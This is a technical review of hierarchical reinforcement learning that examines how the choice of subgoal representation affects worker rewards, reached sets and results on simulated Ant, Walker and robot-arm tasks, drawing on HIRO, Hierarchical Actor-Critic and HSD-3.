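# Choosing the representation space in which subgoals are specified

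## Two-level agents and what counts as reaching a subgoal

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, an agent makes decisions on more than one time scale. In the common two-level form, a higher-level policy (the manager) sets a subgoal every few steps, and a lower-level policy (the worker) earns reward for reaching it. The manager may specify the subgoal as a complete description of the agent's body, a pair of map coordinates, or a point in an abstract space that a neural network has learned. This choice of space determines which outcomes count as reaching the subgoal, and so which behaviour the worker learns.

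*Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, gives the standard definitions from ordinary reinforcement learning that this section uses. At each time step the agent is in a state, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a next state, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. A policy assigns to each state a probability distribution over actions. The agent is trained to find a policy with a high expected return. The return is the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state.

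### Two policies and two rewards

Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, set out the two-level agent as follows. A representation map f sends every state to a point in a space of d dimensions, the subgoal space. Every c steps the manager observes the current state and picks a point g in that space. For the next c steps the worker chooses the actions, and for each move to a next state s′ it earns

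worker reward = −D(f(s′), g)

where D is a distance, usually the ordinary Euclidean one. The reward is zero when f(s′) lands exactly on g, and it falls as the gap widens. Over the c steps the worker maximises the discounted sum of these payments, so it does best by closing the gap early and keeping it closed. Then the manager picks again. If c is 10, an episode of 500 steps holds only 50 manager decisions.

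The manager receives the environment's reward for the task. The worker's reward comes from inside the agent, so Klissarov and colleagues define the two kinds of reward separately. *S3* (Srivastava and Jerath, 2026), which proposes an extra reward for the manager, still uses this arrangement. It calls the two policies Manager and Worker and rewards the worker by distance to the subgoal. Systems differ in how the manager specifies g. HIRO, which Nachum, Lee and colleagues introduced in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018), uses a displacement from the current state instead of an absolute position, but still measures distance in the same chosen coordinates.

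In general, f does not filter what the worker can observe. In the experiments with learned representations, Nachum and colleagues feed the worker the whole observation, and the agent uses f only to compute the worker's reward. If f ignores the joint angles, the worker can still have all of them among its inputs, but it earns no direct reward for using them.

### The reached set

A distance gives a graded reward, but designers also need a rule for when a subgoal counts as reached. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), which presents a method for training one policy on many goals, treats each goal as a yes-or-no test on states, and the agent achieves the goal in any state that passes. The test can specify the whole state or only some of its properties. For example, if a state consists of two numbers (x, y), a goal can fix x and leave y free. *Hierarchical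 Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight* (2018) also allows this, defining a goal as typically "a state or a set of states".

Put in terms of the representation map, the reached set of a subgoal g is

R(g) = all states s with D(f(s), g) ≤ ε

where ε is the tolerance. The robot-arm experiments of Andrychowicz and colleagues show how large such a set can be. The simulated state there contains the angles and velocities of all the arm's joints, together with the position, rotation and velocity of each object. The goal is the desired position of one object, within ε. A puck at rest on the target and a puck sliding across it at speed pass the test equally at that instant, as does any posture of the arm.

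If two states s₁ and s₂ have the same image, f(s₁) = f(s₂), then D(f(s₁), g) = D(f(s₂), g) for every subgoal g. The worker therefore gets the same reward for arriving in either state, and at any tolerance, either both states count as reaching g or neither does. Any part of the state that f ignores is an excluded coordinate, and the two states may differ in it as much as physics allows.

Raising the tolerance ε and dropping a coordinate from f both enlarge the reached set. Raising ε from 0.1 to 0.5 lets the worker stop further from the subgoal in every direction that f retains, while dropping a coordinate removes the limit in that direction. Dwiel, Candadai and colleagues (2019) note in *Hierarchical Policy Learning is Sensitive to Goal Space Design* that the designer of a two-level agent must both choose the goal space and define success within it.

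### One map, two abstractions

The map f is a state abstraction for the worker, because it groups together states that then receive the same reward. It is also an action abstraction for the manager, because the manager's actions are subgoals. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2021) make this point in *Learning Subgoal Representations with Slow Dynamics*, as do Nachum and colleagues, who observe that a representation learned on states is a way of abstracting actions.

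The two jobs conflict. If f is the identity, the manager has to search a space as large as the state space, and the worker receives a complicated subgoal that is hard to reach. Li and colleagues conclude that such a hierarchy has no advantage over a single policy, though HIRO's results, which come from a space close to the full state, make that conclusion seem too strong. Compressing the space to two numbers gives the manager far less to search but makes its instructions vaguer, because each pair of numbers stands for every state that shares them. Compression may also leave the manager unable to produce the best behaviour, a loss that Nachum and colleagues measure as the suboptimality of a representation.

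Dwiel and colleagues isolated the manager's side of this in an experiment with a simulated robot arm. Its subgoals were x, y and z positions, a space already known to work well, which they degraded in controlled ways. One change was to add a fourth number that is always zero, like an unused dimension in a learned code. A single-level agent trained on the same goals performed no differently. The two-level agent had converged after 10 epochs of training in the original space, but with the extra number it had not converged after 100. The arm and the task were unchanged, but the manager could now set subgoals with a non-zero fourth number, which the worker could never fully reach. Dwiel and colleagues explain that the manager failed to learn that only a small part of its action space was valid. Two remedies from the earlier literature, penalizing unreachable subgoals and relabelling past subgoals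 with what the worker had achieved, did not fix the problem.

Rotating the axes by 45 degrees, however, made no difference to either agent. This is expected given how the worker reward is defined, since a rotation leaves Euclidean distances, and therefore the reached sets, unchanged. The experiments used two simple arm tasks, so the size of the effects may not carry over to other robots.

### The Ant tasks

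Much of the evidence about subgoal spaces comes from one simulated robot, the *Ant*. The version in Gymnasium, a public library of simulated tasks, has a freely moving torso and four two-part legs, and each action applies torques at eight hinges. An agent has to learn to make the robot walk before it can learn to navigate, so the Ant is a natural test of dividing the work between a manager that navigates and a worker that moves the legs.

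The HIRO paper supplied three tasks. In Ant Maze, the ant starts at (0, 0) in a ⊃-shaped corridor 8 units wide and is tested on reaching (0, 16), at the corridor's other end. The straight line to the target is 16 units long but runs through a wall, and the route around the wall is about 48 units. The task reward is minus the straight-line distance to the target, so it falls from −16 at the start to about −22.6 at the first corner. In Ant Push, a movable block sits between the ant and a target at (0, 19). If the ant walks straight forward, it pushes the block into a position that blocks the way, so the ant must first go left around the block and then push it to the right. In Ant Fall, the ant starts on a raised platform with a chasm in front of the target. It has to walk to the right, push a block into the chasm and cross on top of it.

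Episodes in all three tasks last 500 steps, and Nachum and colleagues count a success when the ant is within 5 units of the target on the last step. This generous tolerance applies to the task as a whole. They also let the episode continue if the ant falls over, so a worker that overturns the ant leaves the manager with an overturned ant for the remaining steps.

The work on near-optimal representations added Ant Block, in which the ant pushes a small block (0.8 units wide) to a target in a 16-by-16 room. The task reward depends on the block's position. If f keeps only the ant's own x and y, the block's position is excluded, and the worker's reward is the same wherever the block ends up. f can retain only what the agent observes. Nachum and colleagues include the block's coordinates in the observation for Ant Block, but for Ant Push and Ant Fall they list only the ant's position, orientation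 and limbs. In a harder version, they replace the ant's x and y with a coarse five-by-five-pixel top-down image that shows walls, movable blocks and chasms.

*Probabilistic Subgoal Representations for Hierarchical Reinforcement learning* (2024) and Srivastava and Jerath still use the maze, push and fall tasks. Tasks with the same name may be different tests, however, so it is safer to compare results within a paper than between papers. Nachum and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.92 for HIRO on Ant Push, taking the best policy found in 10 million steps, while *Probabilistic Subgoal Representations for Hierarchical Reinforcement learning* lists HIRO at 0.00 on a task of the same name.

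Other ant mazes have different rules. *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (2026) specifies the goal as an (x, y) location and ends the episode if the torso's height leaves the range from 0.2 to 1. This rule constrains the ant's body, even though the goal specifies only a location. In *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the ant's state has 29 numbers, and the goal uses two of them.

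### Three end states

An example shows how much the choice of f matters. Suppose the manager sets the subgoal x = 4, y = 0, with the torso upright and the eight joints at given angles. Consider three states the worker might be in after its c steps, with positions in metres and angles in radians.

| End state | Position | Torso | Joints | Distance under x, y | Distance under full state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
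| A | (4.0, 0.1) | upright | each 0.3 off | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| B | (4.1, 0) | on its back, 3.14 off | each 0.3 off | 0.10 | 3.25 |
| C | (3.2, 0) | upright | exact | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Suppose first that f keeps only x and y. A and B are each 0.1 from the subgoal and C is 0.8 away, so the worker earns −0.1 for either A or B and −0.8 for C. The ant lying on its back ties for the best result. With a tolerance of 0.5, A and B are in the reached set and C is not.

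If f keeps all eleven numbers, the distance for A is √(0.1² + 8 × 0.3²) = √0.73, or about 0.85. For B, the torso adds 3.14² under the root, which brings the distance to about 3.25. C's only error is the 0.8 metres, so its distance is 0.80, the smallest of the three. C, which stopped well short, therefore gets slightly more reward than A, which arrived with its legs in a different pose. A tolerance of 0.5 now admits none of the three, and a tolerance of 0.82 admits only C.

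The example simplifies the torso's orientation to a single tilt angle. LAMOUR's *MuJoCo Ant Environment Documentation* gives it as a quaternion, four numbers that encode a rotation. With the quaternion, half a turn onto the back adds a distance of √2 instead of 3.14, and B comes to about 1.65. The order of the three states stays the same.

The order of A and C is much easier to reverse. The full-state distance adds squared metres to squared radians as if they were the same unit, so eight joint errors of 0.3 radians count as much as a displacement of 0.85 metres. Multiplying the joint angles by 0.9 first lowers A's distance to 0.77, below C's. Choosing f therefore includes choosing how to scale each coordinate, even when f discards nothing.

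Someone watching the robot in a maze would probably rank A first, C second and B last, since A has arrived, C can walk on and B may not be able to. Neither space gives that order, but a map that keeps x, y and the torso's tilt does, with distances of 0.1 for A, 0.8 for C and about 3.14 for B. A person who knew the task had to recognize that the tilt mattered and the joint angles did not.

These figures are rewards for a single step, and the worker maximises the sum of rewards over many steps. An overturned ant may fail to get closer to its subgoal later, so a worker rewarded only on x and y can still lose reward by falling over, but only through the fall's effect on later distances. Falling can also affect the manager's task reward, but the manager cannot specify that the ant should arrive upright, because every subgoal it can set is a pair of coordinates.

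### Where the map comes from

The simplest way to obtain f is to use the state itself. HIRO uses the ant's position, orientation and joint angles, while Hierarchical Actor-Critic, another two-level method from the same period, uses the whole observation. A designer can instead select a few coordinates by hand, as in *Hierarchical Skills for Efficient Exploration* (2021), where the coordinates are features of a walking robot's body. FeUdal Networks learn the space from the task reward, along with everything else. An agent can also take the space from a network trained for another purpose. Director, a later system, uses an autoencoder, which compresses an observation and then reconstructs it.

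Several methods train f specifically for use in a hierarchy. Nachum and colleagues derive their loss function from a bound on the suboptimality of the representation. Li and colleagues' method, LESSON, uses a slowness objective, which favours features that change little from one time step to the next. Eigenoptions are skills that move along directions computed from the graph Laplacian, a matrix built from the connections between states, or from the successor representation, which records how often the agent can expect to visit each state in future. Whenever f changes during training, the meaning of subgoals already in the agent's memory changes too. HESS and HLPS address this drift.

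HIQL learns from recorded data. According to *Efficient Hierarchical Implicit Flow Q-learning for Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it extracts both its manager and its worker from a single value function. Its subgoal space can come from the same function. In the remaining approach, a subgoal directly specifies a set of states instead of a point in a space, either as a region of the state space or as a sentence in ordinary language.

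## Subgoals as full states: HIRO and Hierarchical Actor-Critic

The simplest choice of f leaves the state unchanged, so the manager gives the worker a full state to reach. HIRO and Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC) both start from this idea, but in their experiments both leave some coordinates out of the subgoal or test only loosely whether the worker has reached them.

### HIRO's subgoals

In HIRO the manager's output g is a displacement, meaning the change in the observed coordinates that the worker should produce over the next c steps. If the state is s_t when the manager decides, the target is s_t + g_t. For each move to a next state the worker earns

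r_t = −‖s_t + g_t − s_{t+1}‖

where the bars denote Euclidean length. After the move, the same displacement would point to a different target, because it would start from a different state. HIRO therefore re-expresses the subgoal at every step by a fixed rule:

g_{t+1} = s_t + g_t − s_{t+1}

For example, if the ant's position along one coordinate is x = 2 and the subgoal is +3, the target is x = 5. If the ant moves to 2.4, the worker receives a reward of −2.6 and the subgoal becomes +2.6. If it then slips back to 2.3, the reward is −2.7 and the subgoal becomes +2.7. The target stays at 5 throughout. One advantage of displacements is that +3 means the same thing anywhere in the maze, so the manager can use the same output range at every location.

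In the general definition, g has as many dimensions as the state. For the ant, however, Nachum and colleagues use only "all positional observations", which are the torso's x, y and z, its orientation as a quaternion, and the angles of the eight leg joints, 15 numbers in total. The agent also observes its velocities, the current time step and the location of the task's target, but these are excluded coordinates, because the reward and the re-expression rule don't use them.

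This is why HIRO's subgoal space can be described as either the state or a handcrafted space. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) says that HIRO does not abstract the state between its two levels, which is accurate in that no network transforms the coordinates. But a person decided to include positions in the subgoal and leave out velocities, and also set how far the manager can move each coordinate. The limits are 10 units in x and y, 0.5 in z and 1 in each orientation number, and the joint limits come from the ant's model file.

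The worker's reward is available from the first step of training, since there is no representation to learn beforehand. To test whether this matters, Nachum and colleagues built a variant of HIRO that passes observations through a small neural network and sets subgoals in the network's output, as FeUdal Networks do. The variant's success rate was 0.0 on Ant Maze, Ant Push and Ant Fall, where HIRO with raw coordinates scored 0.99, 0.92 and 0.66. The official code for FeUdal Networks was not available, so they reproduced its components. The result is good evidence against this way of learning a subgoal space on these tasks, but it doesn't rule out others.

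HIRO also corrects for changes in the worker during training. A subgoal stored in the replay buffer may now produce different behaviour than it did when the manager chose it. When the manager learns from an old decision, HIRO therefore replaces the stored subgoal with whichever of ten candidates would have made the current worker most likely to take the recorded actions. The candidates are the original subgoal, the displacement that occurred, and eight random points around that displacement. Raw coordinates make this easy because the agent can compute the displacement by subtracting one observation from another.

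Another of the paper's experiments shows how much a worker has to learn in such a large space. Nachum and colleagues trained the worker on past experience relabelled with randomly chosen subgoals. The worker learned faster at first, but its performance soon levelled off. They suggest that it had to learn to satisfy almost any conceivable subgoal, rather than only those the manager set.

### Hierarchical Actor-Critic

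Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017) proposed HAC in *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*. HAC can have more than two levels, but two are enough to explain it. Formally, its subgoal space is the entire state space, which for the ant consists of joint positions and velocities. The worker has at most H actions to reach a subgoal. It receives a reward of −1 for each action that fails to reach the subgoal and 0 for the action that does, so a near miss earns the same reward as a distant one.

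With such a sparse reward, an untrained worker would rarely succeed. HAC addresses this with what Levy and colleagues call hindsight. If the worker aimed for state A but ended in state B, the agent stores an additional copy of that experience with B as the subgoal, so the copy counts as a success. This is the method of *Hindsight Experience Replay*, applied at each level.

HAC rewrites the manager's experience differently. Suppose the manager set state A as the subgoal and the worker ended in state B. HAC records B as both the subgoal and the result, as if the worker had done what it was told. The manager can then learn which sequences of states lead to the task's goal while the worker is still learning to move.

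Because of this relabelling, the manager learns only about subgoals that the worker reached, and its value estimates for all the others are guesses. Some of these guesses will be too high, and the manager will then choose those subgoals. HAC corrects this by testing 30 per cent of the manager's subgoals. During a test, the worker acts without the random noise it normally adds for exploration. If it misses the subgoal, the manager receives a penalty of −H, the lowest value estimate HAC allows. In the robotics tasks, H was 10 for three-level agents and generally between 20 and 30 for two-level agents.

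The test's effect on a subgoal depends on which workers can reach it. A subgoal that no worker could reach in H actions appears only in penalty records, so its estimated value tends towards −H. The test has almost no effect on subgoals that the current worker can reach. If a better worker could reach the subgoal but the current one cannot, the penalties lower the estimate while the hindsight records raise it. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight*, an intermediate version of the work, acknowledges this conflict and says it should fade as the worker improves.

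Levy and colleagues checked the procedure with three-level agents. Without subgoal tests, the upper levels always learned to set subgoals that the level below could not reach. When the agent penalized every miss, including those caused by exploration noise, the upper levels set subgoals that were too close and needed long sequences of them. *Learning Functionally Decomposed Hierarchies for Continuous Control Tasks with Path Planning* (2020), from a different team, also reports that both kinds of hindsight and the subgoal tests were effective.

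In the final version of the HAC paper, two-level HAC clearly outperformed HIRO on an inverted pendulum, a robot arm and an ant that had to reach a location. Both methods use the state as the subgoal space, so this comparison provides little evidence about that choice. HAC's advantage more likely comes from hindsight, which HIRO lacks and which matters most when rewards are sparse.

### Tolerances for each coordinate

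In a grid world, an agent can reach a subgoal exactly. A robot with continuous joint angles never will, so HAC needs a tolerance. For the pendulum task, Dwiel and colleagues describe the test as a box of manually chosen size around the desired position, combined with a limit on velocity. Position and velocity therefore have separate tolerances. In general, a test of this kind gives the reached set

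R(g) = all states s with |s_i − g_i| ≤ ε_i for every coordinate i

where ε_i is the tolerance for coordinate i.

A very wide tolerance is equivalent to dropping the coordinate. Suppose a joint can move only between −0.5 and 0.5 radians. Two of its angles can differ by at most 1 radian, so with a tolerance of 1, every angle passes whatever the manager specified, and the joint has no effect on the worker's reward, just as if f had left it out. The only difference is that the manager still outputs a number for the joint and the worker still receives it as an input, so both networks have to learn to ignore it.

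Separate tolerances can also distinguish outcomes that one distance over all coordinates cannot easily distinguish. In the earlier example, ant A arrived upright with its legs in a different pose, B arrived on its back, and C stopped 0.8 metres short. If the tolerance is 0.5 for x, y and the torso's tilt, and π for each joint, which allows any angle, then A passes, B fails on tilt and C fails on position. Setting these tolerances takes the same knowledge of the task as choosing the coordinates.

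The final HAC paper says that its thresholds were "hand-crafted" and refers readers to the published code for details. It gives neither the threshold values nor a list of the coordinates used in each task. An earlier version, *Hierarchical Actor-Critic* (Levy, Platt and Saenko, February 2018), lists the coordinates for a somewhat different set of five tasks. In all five, the state consists of joint positions and joint velocities.

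| Task | Requirement | Coordinates in the subgoal |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, climb | Touch the highest point | x, y position |
| Pendulum, balance | Reach the top and stay there | x, y position and angular velocity |
| UR5 reacher (a robot arm) | Move the gripper to a given point | x, y, z position of the gripper |
| Cartpole | Swing the pole up, with almost no velocity and the cart below the target | x, y positions and velocity |
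| Pick-and-place | Carry one rod to another | x, y positions |

The subgoals in three of the five tasks omit velocity, and the arm's subgoal also omits its posture. In every task the subgoal has the same coordinates as the task's goal. The designers therefore chose the subgoal space using their knowledge of what counts as success, even though the method's general description calls for the whole state. This choice matters in the two pendulum tasks, because a pendulum passing through the top at speed has the correct x and y, which is enough for climbing but not for balancing.

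### What the extra coordinates cost

Like the full-state distance in the earlier example, HIRO's reward mixes units, and it applies no weights. Including velocities would make this worse, because errors of 3 radians per second in eight joint velocities would add as much to the distance as a position error of 8.5 units, which is more than the width of the maze corridor. Gym Library's ant documentation lists 84 contact forces and torques in addition to joint angles and velocities. If f were the identity on that observation, the worker would also earn reward for matching the force on each part of the ant's body.

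Dividing each of HIRO's coordinates by the range available to the manager, which is 10 for x and 0.5 for height, would give the coordinates equal weight even though they are not equally important for crossing a maze. An error of 0.5 in height would count as much as an error of 10 units in x. HAC avoids adding different units by testing each coordinate against its own tolerance, but the designer must still judge the scale of each one. A subgoal is reached when the largest of the ratios |s_i − g_i| / ε_i is at most 1, so each tolerance serves as the unit of measurement for its coordinate.

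A full-state subgoal also includes a target posture, even when any posture would do. This affects a HIRO worker more when it is close to the target. Suppose all eight joints are 0.5 radians off. If the ant is also 10 units away, the distance is √(100 + 2), or about 10.1, and a perfect pose would reduce the worker's penalty by only 0.1 per step. One unit away, the distance is √(1 + 2), or about 1.73, and the pose accounts for 0.73 of it. The posture therefore hardly interferes with walking towards a distant target, but it competes with the position when the target is close. This may partly explain why HIRO works as well as it does with joint angles in its subgoals.

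Irrelevant coordinates do more damage under a pass-or-fail test, because the worker must bring every coordinate within tolerance at once. If it met each tolerance independently with probability 0.9, it would reach a two-coordinate subgoal 81 per cent of the time and a 15-coordinate subgoal about 21 per cent. Real joints do not move independently, so these figures are only an illustration.

Many subgoals the manager can express do not correspond to any possible state. A quaternion represents a rotation only if its four numbers, taken as a vector, have length 1. HIRO's manager can increase each number independently by up to 1. From an upright torso at (1, 0, 0, 0), a displacement of (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) gives a target of (1.5, 0.5, 0, 0), whose length is about 1.58. The closest valid orientation is 0.58 away, so the worker loses at least that much reward at every step, however well it acts. HIRO's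 graded reward is still highest at the closest possible state, but a strict test of whether the worker reached the subgoal would fail every time. The manager can also combine a low torso with leg angles that would put the feet below the floor.

*Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) presents a method that learns the extent of its subgoal space instead of having a designer set it. A separate policy outputs the width of the range from which subgoals come. In tasks where a cage confines the robot, the learned ranges adjusted to the barriers. Learning the range helps when a subgoal is unreachable because it is too far away or behind a wall. But a range for each coordinate cannot, by itself, exclude impossible combinations of values that are each possible alone, such as a quaternion of the wrong length.

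Full-state subgoals are even harder to use with images. If the observation is an image of 100 by 100 pixels, so is the subgoal, and the manager has to produce 10,000 numbers that look like a view of the environment. Distance between images is also a poor measure of progress. Suppose the robot appears as one white pixel on a black background. Whether the robot is two pixels from its target or 80, the image differs from the desired one in exactly two pixels. The distance is √2 in both cases, so the worker's reward doesn't increase as the robot approaches. In the later work on near-optimal representations, a baseline that used the whole observation as its subgoal space failed.

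### Adding one useless dimension

Dwiel and colleagues ran the experiments introduced earlier on OpenAI's simulated Fetch robot arm. In the reach task, the arm moves its gripper to a random location, and in pick-and-place, it moves an object from one random location to another. The researchers compared a single policy trained with hindsight against a two-level HAC agent. They rotated the subgoal space, added a constant fourth number, added noise, and tried every combination of the three. These changes imitate flaws that a learned representation might have. They ran each combination of method and subgoal space 100 times on reach and 20 times on pick-and-place.

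The 45-degree rotation reported earlier did no harm, even though that angle mixes two factors the most. For these two tasks, this is evidence against many researchers' expectation that learned representations are more useful when each dimension corresponds to one real factor, such as x alone.

The noise was random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, added to each coordinate; the tolerance was 0.1. It slowed the single policy's learning on both tasks and had a negligible effect on the two-level agent. According to the paper's abstract, noise had no effect, which fits only the two-level agent's results. Noise about four times as large eventually made the task impossible to learn.

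The constant fourth number, by contrast, harmed only the two-level agent. Dwiel and colleagues thought the manager had not learned which small part of its action space was valid. To test this, they removed the extra number from the manager's own goal but kept it in the subgoals that the manager sets. The agent still failed to converge in all ten runs, which suggests that the manager's outputs caused the problem. Two remedies, HAC's own penalty and relabelling, did not help.

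In the paper, the manager could set each number between −0.1 and 0.1, and a goal counted as reached within a Euclidean distance of 0.1. If the same tolerance applied to subgoals, a fourth number of 0.06 would still leave the arm a margin of 0.08 in the three real dimensions. At 0.08 the margin falls to 0.06, and at 0.1 it disappears. Most values of the fourth number would therefore make subgoals harder to reach, but not impossible. The problem would be much harder if the manager often chose values near the limits than if it chose at random, but the paper does not report which values it chose. The proposed explanation is plausible, though the experiment does not show exactly how the failure happened.

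The same figures suggest that the form of the test matters. If the fourth number had its own tolerance of 0.1, every value the manager could choose would pass, so the useless dimension would not affect whether the worker succeeded. Dwiel and colleagues mention they were exploring other definitions of success that might make HAC more robust.

### What a full-state space preserves

If f is the identity, no two states have the same image, so the manager can specify any distinction the task depends on without the designer having to predict it. For example, it can specify that a pendulum is at rest or that an ant is upright. If the tolerance is tight enough, the reached set contains only states that closely resemble the subgoal in every respect. The map also stays fixed during training, so a stored subgoal always refers to the same state.

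This advantage extends only to what the agent observes, and in Ant Push the agent does not observe the movable block. HIRO still solved the task, with its manager sending the ant along a route where it pushed the block aside.

Gürtler, Büchler and Martius (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning With Timed Subgoals*, identify a further advantage of using full states as subgoals. HAC relabels the manager's choices, replacing each chosen subgoal with the state the worker actually reached. If the subgoal is a full state, the relabelled choice completely determines the next state, regardless of the worker's current skill. Gürtler and colleagues prove that the distribution of the relabelled records therefore stays the same throughout training, apart from how often each choice occurs. The penalties for missed subgoals are an exception, since they depend on what the worker can do at the time.

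The proof fails when the subgoal covers only part of the state. Suppose the subgoal specifies only the robot's position, and a nearby platform moves on its own. A slow worker and a fast worker may both reach that position, but the platform will be in a different place when each arrives. What the manager records for the same subgoal will therefore change as the worker gets faster.

Even so, Gürtler and colleagues advise against full-state subgoals in such environments. The manager would have to specify where the platform will be, which the worker cannot influence, and could set feasible subgoals only after learning the environment's full dynamics. They restrict the subgoal to the part of the state that the agent directly controls, and the manager also sets an arrival time. The worker's speed then no longer affects where the platform is when the worker arrives. Their proof of this assumes that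 the robot does not influence the platform, so it does not cover moments when the two interact.

### Full-state subgoals since then

Researchers have mostly moved away from full-state subgoals. *Enhancing Exploration and Exploitation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Subgoal Graph Learning* (Zhang and Xing, 2026) describes using the state space directly as an early approach that was inefficient in high dimensions, because the subgoal space grows exponentially. With ten settings for each coordinate, two coordinates give 100 possible subgoals and HIRO's 15 give 10¹⁵. The count gives an idea of how much more the manager has to learn, although a neural network does not search the subgoals one by one.

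According to Zhang and Xing, most current methods specify subgoals in either a learned representation or a space defined in advance for the task, often just x and y. They point out that hand-chosen coordinates may be unavailable in an unknown environment and that learned spaces can be unstable during training. Their own method learns the space, but their general description of two-level agents still includes HIRO's rule for re-expressing a relative subgoal at each step, as well as the simpler option of an absolute target.

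## Subgoals as a few chosen coordinates, and what the worker does with the rest

A designer can keep only a few coordinates in f instead of giving the worker a full state as its subgoal. The usual choice for a maze is x and y, but the right choice is less obvious for tasks that require raising a foot or lowering the torso. The designer also has to consider what will happen to the excluded coordinates.

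### Thirty-one subgoal spaces for one robot

In *Hierarchical Skills for Efficient Exploration*, Gehring and colleagues compared many such choices on their main robot, the Walker, a simulated two-legged body that moves in a vertical plane. They chose five of its features: the torso's position along the direction of travel (X), its height (Z), its forward or backward tilt (Y), and the position of each foot relative to the torso. Any non-empty combination of the five can serve as a subgoal space, which gives 2⁵ − 1 = 31 spaces. The smallest spaces contain one number, and the largest contains seven because each foot's position takes two.

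Before it sees any task, the worker practises in an empty environment, where a single neural network learns to reach subgoals in all 31 spaces. For each practice episode the training program draws a subset F at random and then a subgoal g in that space. A row of ones and zeros in the worker's input marks the features that count. For a move from s to s′ the worker earns

worker reward = ‖f_F(s) − g‖ − ‖f_F(s′) − g‖

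where f_F keeps only the features in F and rescales each one so that its range runs from −1 to 1. This pays for the reduction in distance, whereas HIRO charges for the distance that remains. If the worker starts 2 units from the subgoal and stops 0.5 units away, its rewards add up to 1.5 before discounting, whichever route it took. The Walker also pays a small cost for control effort.

The rescaling determines how much an error in one feature counts relative to an error in another. The Walker's X range is 6 metres and its height range is only 0.55 metres, so an error of 10 centimetres in height counts as much as an error of about 1.1 metres in X.

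When practice ends, the worker stops learning, and a manager with two policies learns each task. One policy picks the subset F, and the other picks a subgoal within it. Both choose again every five steps, or at every step in a pole-balancing task that needs quick reactions. They learn from the task reward and share one value estimate. The manager observes obstacles and balls, while the worker observes only the robot's own body. Because F can change within an episode, the manager chooses the map f as well as the subgoal. Gehring and colleagues call the method HSD-3.

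### Which features worked on which task

The Walker had seven tasks: jump over hurdles, duck under limbo bars, get past alternating hurdles and bars, climb and descend stairs, cross gaps, kick a ball into a target on a wall (GoalWall), and balance a pole on its body. The first six tasks rewarded only passing an obstacle or step, or scoring a goal.

For each task and each of the 31 feature subsets, the researchers trained managers that had to use that subset throughout. No subset was best on every task. The three torso features X, Y and Z worked well on most tasks but poorly on Gaps and GoalWall. GoalWall required control of the feet, and even with it only a few runs came close to the best possible score. Managers using all five features made progress on every task, but those using smaller subsets generally did better.

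The following table gives the average return after 7.5 million steps, with the standard deviation over nine runs.

| Task | All five features | Best fixed subset | HSD-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurdles | 15.0 ± 1.4 | 15.0 ± 1.0 | 15.3 ± 2.0 |
| Limbo | 11.0 ± 1.0 | 12.2 ± 1.0 | 11.7 ± 0.9 |
| Hurdles and limbo | 10.8 ± 1.4 | 12.7 ± 1.3 | 11.8 ± 1.3 |
| Stairs | 15.2 ± 0.9 | 16.2 ± 1.3 | 17.2 ± 0.7 |
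| Gaps | 14.5 ± 9.3 | 14.0 ± 11.3 | 15.1 ± 8.9 |
| GoalWall | 0.4 ± 0.5 | 0.5 ± 0.5 | 0.9 ± 0.1 |
| Pole balance | 789.5 ± 79.1 | 868.2 ± 91.1 | 876.0 ± 36.9 |

The middle column has an unfair advantage, because the researchers found the best subset for each task by training with all 31. HSD-3 came close or did better without this search. Its clearest gain is on GoalWall, where four of the nine runs with the best fixed subset and five of the nine with all features never scored. The differences on Gaps mean little, since two runs of each method failed outright and the spread is very wide.

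On the stairs, HSD-3 changed its subgoal space during the episode. In one episode, it controlled the torso's X and Z in a regular pattern on the way up, then switched to a different pattern to run across the top. On the way down, it set targets for the right foot to keep its balance. A variant that tried to settle on one subset per task by trial and error failed on most of the tasks.

Gehring and colleagues repeated part of the study on a Humanoid with 21 joints and found that the best choice depended on the body. On Hurdles and Stairs, the full set was the best single space. On Limbo, the most effective spaces controlled only forward movement and leaning. The manager with the full set never learned to pass the bars this way. No hierarchical agent made significant progress on GoalWall or Gaps. The researchers call these results preliminary, and they excluded most of the Humanoid's joints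 from the start.

The study also estimated the chance that the Walker's worker could reach a random subgoal, and found that it fell as the number of features rose. One reason is that some subgoals are impossible, as with HIRO's quaternions. A foot can reach only a region shaped roughly like a half moon, but the training program drew the foot's targets from a rectangle. Combining features increases the share of impossible subgoals.

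Practice on small subsets nevertheless helped with large ones. A worker that had practised all 31 spaces earned higher returns on most tasks than one that had practised only the full space, even when the manager used the full space for both. On GoalWall, the manager made no progress with the worker that had practised only the full space.

### The coordinates that HIRO emphasised

HIRO's success with 15 coordinates is weak evidence against choosing only a few, because in Ant Maze its worker gets most of its reward for moving in x and y, where the errors are numerically largest. Gehring and colleagues removed this imbalance by dividing each coordinate's error by the range available to HIRO's manager, so that all 15 contributed equally to the worker reward. The agent then reached only the nearest of three test locations, at (16, 0), and never the target at the corridor's far end.

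The test used three runs on one maze, but the effect was large. It suggests that HIRO worked in the maze partly because its full-state reward was close to a reward for x and y alone. The units of the state variables gave those two coordinates most of the weight, without anyone having to specify them. Equal weighting does not always prevent learning, since the Walker made progress with all its rescaled features. However, its worker had only seven numbers to control and had been trained to control them in advance.

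### What happens to an excluded coordinate

An excluded coordinate affects the worker's reward only indirectly, through the coordinates that f keeps. What the worker does with it depends on the body and the task, and the effect can be anything from harmless to disastrous.

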